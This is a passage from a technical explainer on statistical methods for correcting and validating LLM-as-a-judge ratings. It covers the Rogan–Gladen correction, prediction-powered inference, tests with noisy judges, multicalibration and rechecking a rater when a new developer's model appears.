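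Since 10% of outputs are bad, the sensitivity is 0.90. The formula fails if the same difficult items mislead both the rater and the annotators, so relabelling is safer.

The panel should relabel a random sample, because rechecking only the items on which the rater and the labels disagree can only raise agreement. The panel should not see the rater's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it.

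The second check is whether the new developer's faults are harder to catch. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of bad outputs, but they do depend on how hard the items are. Suppose the rater catches 95% of blatant faults and 55% of subtle ones, whoever the developer is. If seven eighths of the faults in known developers' outputs are blatant, its sensitivity there is 0.90. If only three eighths of the new developer's faults are blatant, its sensitivity falls to 0.70, even though it catches each kind at the same rate as before. The rater would still miss 30% of this developer's bad outputs, but this can be corrected by improving it on subtle faults in general, and examples from known developers may be enough for that.

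The next possible cause is the threshold. Moving a threshold raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other. In the invented example both fell, so a threshold fault alone can't explain the change. If the scores of good and bad outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, the old rates correspond to an AUC of 0.98 and the new ones to 0.87. Raising the threshold until specificity is back at 0.95 would cut sensitivity to 47%. If the labels are sound and the items are of similar difficulty, the remaining fault is in the ranking, and no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can repair it.

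### Carrying old error rates to a new developer

Often a team mainly wants to know how many of a new developer's outputs are bad. It can estimate this from an imperfect rater if it knows the rater's error rates. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad outputs, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The rater flags the bad outputs it catches and the good ones it gets wrong, so

$$p=s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi).$$

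Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prompted judges.

On the new developer, the invented rater flags $0.70\times0.10+0.15\times0.90=20.5\%$ of outputs. The estimate then depends on which error rates the team uses:

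| Estimate | Calculation | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 20.5% |
| Old rates (0.90, 0.95) | $(0.205-0.05)/0.85$ | 18.2% |
| New rates (0.70, 0.85) | $(0.205-0.15)/0.55$ | 10.0% |

If the true rates are $s'$ and $c'$ but the team uses $s$ and $c$, its estimate is off by

$$\frac{(s'-s)\,\pi+(c-c')(1-\pi)}{s+c-1},$$

here $(-0.02+0.09)/0.85$, or 8.2 points. Most of the error comes from the extra false alarms, because 90% of the outputs are good.

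The mistake does not show in the rater's verdicts. A flagged share of 20.5% fits the old rates with 18.2% bad outputs just as well as the new rates with 10%. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this for judges that give probabilities. Suppose a judge gives every answer on a new task the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Without labels from the new task, any method must return the same probability in both cases, even if it has labels from other tasks, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. They also tried a standard method that adjusts for a new mix of labels using only unlabelled data. It worked when they simulated such a change, but when the task really changed, it made the probabilities worse 49% of the time.

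Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when only the share of bad outputs changes. But reusing one set of error rates for different models can make a comparison less accurate than the raw verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimates put it 33.0 points behind according to one judge and 21.8 according to the other, and both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

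The denominator $J=s+c-1$, called Youden's index, explains why the correction made things worse. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for guessing. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies the mismatch. One judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between models, with intervals. A large difference rules out shared error rates, but a correction that assumes them can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero, and the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

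Published work sometimes relies on this kind of transfer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments make similar points. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, but the study also applied the correction to pairs of human comments. It calls the assumption that the correction holds for those pairs "plausible but untested".

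### Choosing a local threshold

The simplest use of labels from the new source is to choose a new threshold. To limit false alarms, the team scores a sample of outputs that people have labelled as good and sets the threshold so that few of them exceed it. Small samples make this imprecise. If the threshold is the highest score among 99 good outputs, the false-alarm rate will average 1% but exceed 3% one time in 20. The team also needs separate labels to check the result.

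Fewer labels are enough to adjust probabilities. Afrin and Shihab compared adjustments fitted on another task with adjustments fitted on 16 labels from the new one. Their main experiment had eight small judges and eight tasks, which gave 448 transfers. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by one number. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept. The table gives the share of transfers in which the adjustment increased the average squared error of the probabilities:

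| Method | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Much of the difference between 9% and 34% that the study highlights comes from the change of method. Local labels helped Platt scaling a lot and temperature scaling a little. With only 40 items per task, these figures are rough.

Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it cannot help a team whose threshold is 0.5. Platt scaling can make decisions at that threshold worse. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on all the other tasks and kept the threshold at 0.5, the judges accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average loss from their decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A team that adjusts its scores therefore has to choose the threshold again.

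### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average, such as the share of bad outputs, from many of the rater's verdicts and a few human labels. It measures how far the rater is off on the labelled outputs and subtracts that from the rater's figure for all outputs. With $r_j$ for the rater's verdict and $y_j$ for the label (1 if bad) on $m$ labelled outputs,

$$\hat\pi=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_j-y_j).$$

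Suppose the rater has judged 10,000 of the new developer's outputs and flagged 20.5%. The team labels another 200, chosen at random, and finds 20 bad ones. The rater flags 14 of those 20 and 27 of the 180 good ones, so it flags 20.5% of a sample in which 10% are bad. Subtracting this 10.5-point difference from the rate for the 10,000 outputs gives an estimate that 10% of them are bad.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the rater deserves:

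$$\hat\pi=\bar y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_m),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of bad outputs in the labelled sample and $\hat p_m$ the share of that sample that the rater flags. With $\lambda=1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the rater. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value as

$$\lambda=\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(y,r)}{\text{Var}(r)},$$

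where $n$ is the number of outputs without labels. On the new developer this is about 0.30. Their formulas give these 95% margins for the example, if the error rates come from the same 200 labels:

| Method | Rater as on known developers | Rater as on the new developer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the 200 human labels | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.8 points | ±9.4 points |
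| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points | ±3.8 points |

Combined with the rater, 200 labels would be as informative as about 440 if its error rates had not changed, but with the new rates they are as informative as about 240. The Rogan–Gladen correction does much worse than simply counting the labels, because it uses them only to estimate error rates and not to estimate the share of bad outputs directly.

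Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ is the most precise of these methods in large samples, but in practice it can be no more precise than using the human labels alone. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

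Lee and colleagues found similar limits for the Rogan–Gladen correction. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat counting the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

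The labelled sample has to be a random draw from the outputs in question. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) rejected prediction-powered inference because the paper's human labels came from a separate audit, and using them would have required the same unsupported assumption as reusing error rates. It instead used 48 labels to correct each of the two conditions it compared, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197. With very few labels, a correction can produce impossible values. In the study of recommenders, one catalogue had three labelled items for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

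The sampling unit can also differ from the unit that the measure describes. In web search, for example, people label single documents, while the measure describes a whole page of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to that case.

### A test for imperfect judges

Sometimes the question is whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small human-labelled sample and a large set of judge verdicts. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at least $\alpha$. The test first converts $\alpha$ into the share of outputs the judge would flag at that failure rate:

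$$\alpha'=(1-c)+(s+c-1)\,\alpha.$$

The model passes only if the judge flags clearly less than this. For a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail, the critical value is

$$\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2c(1-c)}{m_0}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the labelled sample. The last two terms allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues call the 5% risk guaranteed, but their theorem adds an error term that only disappears as the samples grow, so with few labels it is approximate.

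Suppose the limit is 15%. On the new developer, $\alpha'$ is 23.3% and the critical value is 18.7%. The rater flagged 20.5%, so the model does not pass, even though its true failure rate is 10%. An ordinary test on the 200 human labels would pass it, because 10% is below that test's critical value of 10.8%.

Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge is worth using. With a true failure rate of $R$, their test is more likely than the human-only test to pass an acceptable model if

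$$(s+c-1)^2>\frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2s(1-s)}{R}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2c(1-c)}{1-R}\right].$$

With the old error rates, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.65, so the rater would be useful. On the new developer, they are 0.30 and 1.66. In the experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses, versions of prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the new test. The new test's advantage is that it shows which of the rater's error rates is causing the problem.

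The test can also give the wrong result when it reuses old error rates. Suppose 20% of another developer's outputs are bad, and the rater catches only half of them but keeps its specificity of 0.95. It then flags 14% of outputs. With error rates estimated from 200 labels on known developers, the critical value is 14.9%, so a model that fails 20% of the time would pass a test with a limit of 15%.

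### Fourteen models judging feedback on student programs

Judges can miss most faults. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, and experts labelled the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, even after Jain and colleagues repaired some badly formatted verdicts. These misses have little effect on raw agreement, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

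Jain and colleagues estimated each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points on one of the six labelled models. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the repairs. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, although choosing four as the cut-off also required human labels.

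Their regression estimates the judges' error rates and the models' precision together. If model $i$ has precision $g_i$, and judge $j$ accepts a share $v_j^+$ of valid feedback and rejects a share $v_j^-$ of invalid feedback, the judge should accept a share

$$P_{ij}=g_i\,v_j^+ +(1-g_i)(1-v_j^-)$$

of the model's feedback. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. The regression looks for values that fit the observed shares while staying close to the precision and error rates measured on the labelled models. Without any labelled models, it was off by up to 15.8 points. With five, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

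This is a leave-one-source-out test with a good result, but the comparison with 2.8 makes the result look better than it is. The 1.2 is an average over the six held-out models, while the 2.8 appears to be the largest of six errors. The models also had similar precision, between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of them and 86.5% for the other. Predicting each model's precision from the average of the other five, without any judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points.

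The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. With judges this lenient, small changes in these rates cause large errors in the estimated precision. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback has a $J$ of 0.21. If it accepted only 94% of a new model's valid feedback, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates would underestimate that model's precision by about 9 points. Averaging over 14 judges reduces such errors only if the judges don't all shift in the same direction.

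### Multicalibration

A judge can be well calibrated overall and wrong about particular groups. Suppose a judge says of 1,000 pairs of answers that annotators have an 80% chance of preferring the first. In half the pairs the first answer is the longer one, and annotators prefer it 70% of the time. In the other half they prefer it 90% of the time. The average is exactly 80%, but the judge is 10 points too favorable to long answers. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within every group in some collection, at every level of confidence. For a group $g$ (1 for members, 0 for others) and a confidence band $I$,

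$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,g(x)\,\mathbf 1[f(x)\in I]\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon\,\tau_g,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\tau_g$ scales it to the noise expected in that group.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which adjusts a judge's probabilities in this way. It uses the judge's probability and an embedding of the difference between the two answers to search for groups of pairs in which the judge is systematically wrong, so nobody has to name the groups. On five datasets of human preferences, it lowered the median calibration error linked to answer order by 64%, to length by 60%, and to the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Giving CaLLM the group labels reduced the errors further in every case.

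CaLLM also comes with a bound for groups that nobody named. Let $\lambda$ now be the typical size of the judge's error that the embedding cannot predict, and $\varphi$ the same for membership of the group. If the adjustment has removed all the error that the embedding can predict, the remaining bias in a group that makes up a share $q$ of a confidence band is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,\varphi}{q}.$$

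The bound on the bias is small if the embedding captures either the judge's errors or the group. Otherwise it can be very weak, especially for small groups. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the embedding carries no information about group membership, the bound is 15 points for a group that makes up 10% of the band and 50 points for one that makes up 1%. The paper proves that no adjustment of the same inputs can remove this term in general, because the bias reaches it in some cases.

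An unnamed group still has to be in the calibration data. According to the paper, absent groups may not be protected, and any new developer would be absent. The experiments kept all answers to the same prompt on one side of the split but did not hold out developers or annotators, so they test new prompts but not new developers or annotators. To test a new developer, a team could fit CaLLM without one developer's answers and then measure its calibration on those answers.

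The report of "no significant miscalibration" in 12 of 14 cases is also weaker than it sounds, because miscalibration counted as significant only if the p-value was below 0.00001. On the 709 pairs from MT-Bench, the error linked to answer order was still 13.4%, but it did not count as significant.

### When to restrict the rater

The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference fix an average but leave individual verdicts unchanged. In the invented example, a team with labels from the new developer can correctly estimate that 10% of that developer's outputs are bad, but only 34% of the outputs the rater flags are bad. On known developers with the same share of bad outputs, the figure would be 67%. The rater could still help track the new developer's failure rate, but it should not block that developer's outputs without human review.

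If AUC does not fall and only the threshold varies between sources, the team can keep using the rater to rank answers to the same prompt while it collects labels for a local threshold. If the ranking has failed, the team should stop using the rater on that source until it has refitted the rater, perhaps by continuing to train it on newer outputs, and tested it on another new source. If the rater fails on only one kind of item, excluding that kind may be enough, provided the team can recognise it before rating. For example, the team can exclude items in Portuguese, but not items with subtle faults, because it needs the rater to find those faults.

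When annotators rarely agree with each other on a new source, that is a reason to stop, because you can't tell from any sample of their labels whether the rater works there. If the rater's $J$ is close to zero, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better answer.

### What to recheck when a new model is released

A new release from a rated developer calls for a shorter check than the original validation:

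1. Rescore a fixed set of old items to confirm that the rater itself has not changed.
2. Draw about 200 of the new model's outputs at random and have people label them, mixed with some old items so that a change in the annotators' standards will show.
3. Compute sensitivity, specificity and $J$ on the new outputs, with intervals, and compare them with the previous release.
4. Compare AUC as well, and check the false-alarm rate at the current threshold.
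5. Estimate the new failure rate from these labels, using PPI++ or a simple count, and not from the old error rates.

The share of outputs that the rater flags is available immediately, without labels. If it changes suddenly, there is good reason to start the check early. But a stable share is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in bad outputs and a fall in the rater's sensitivity can cancel out.

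A random sample of 200 outputs will reveal only large changes if faults are rare. If 20 of the outputs are bad and the rater catches 14, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 48% to 85%, which is low enough to show a fall from 90%. If it catches 16, the interval is 58% to 92%, which includes 90%, so the team can't conclude that sensitivity has fallen. To detect smaller falls, the team has to find more bad outputs, for instance by labelling extra outputs that received high scores and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.
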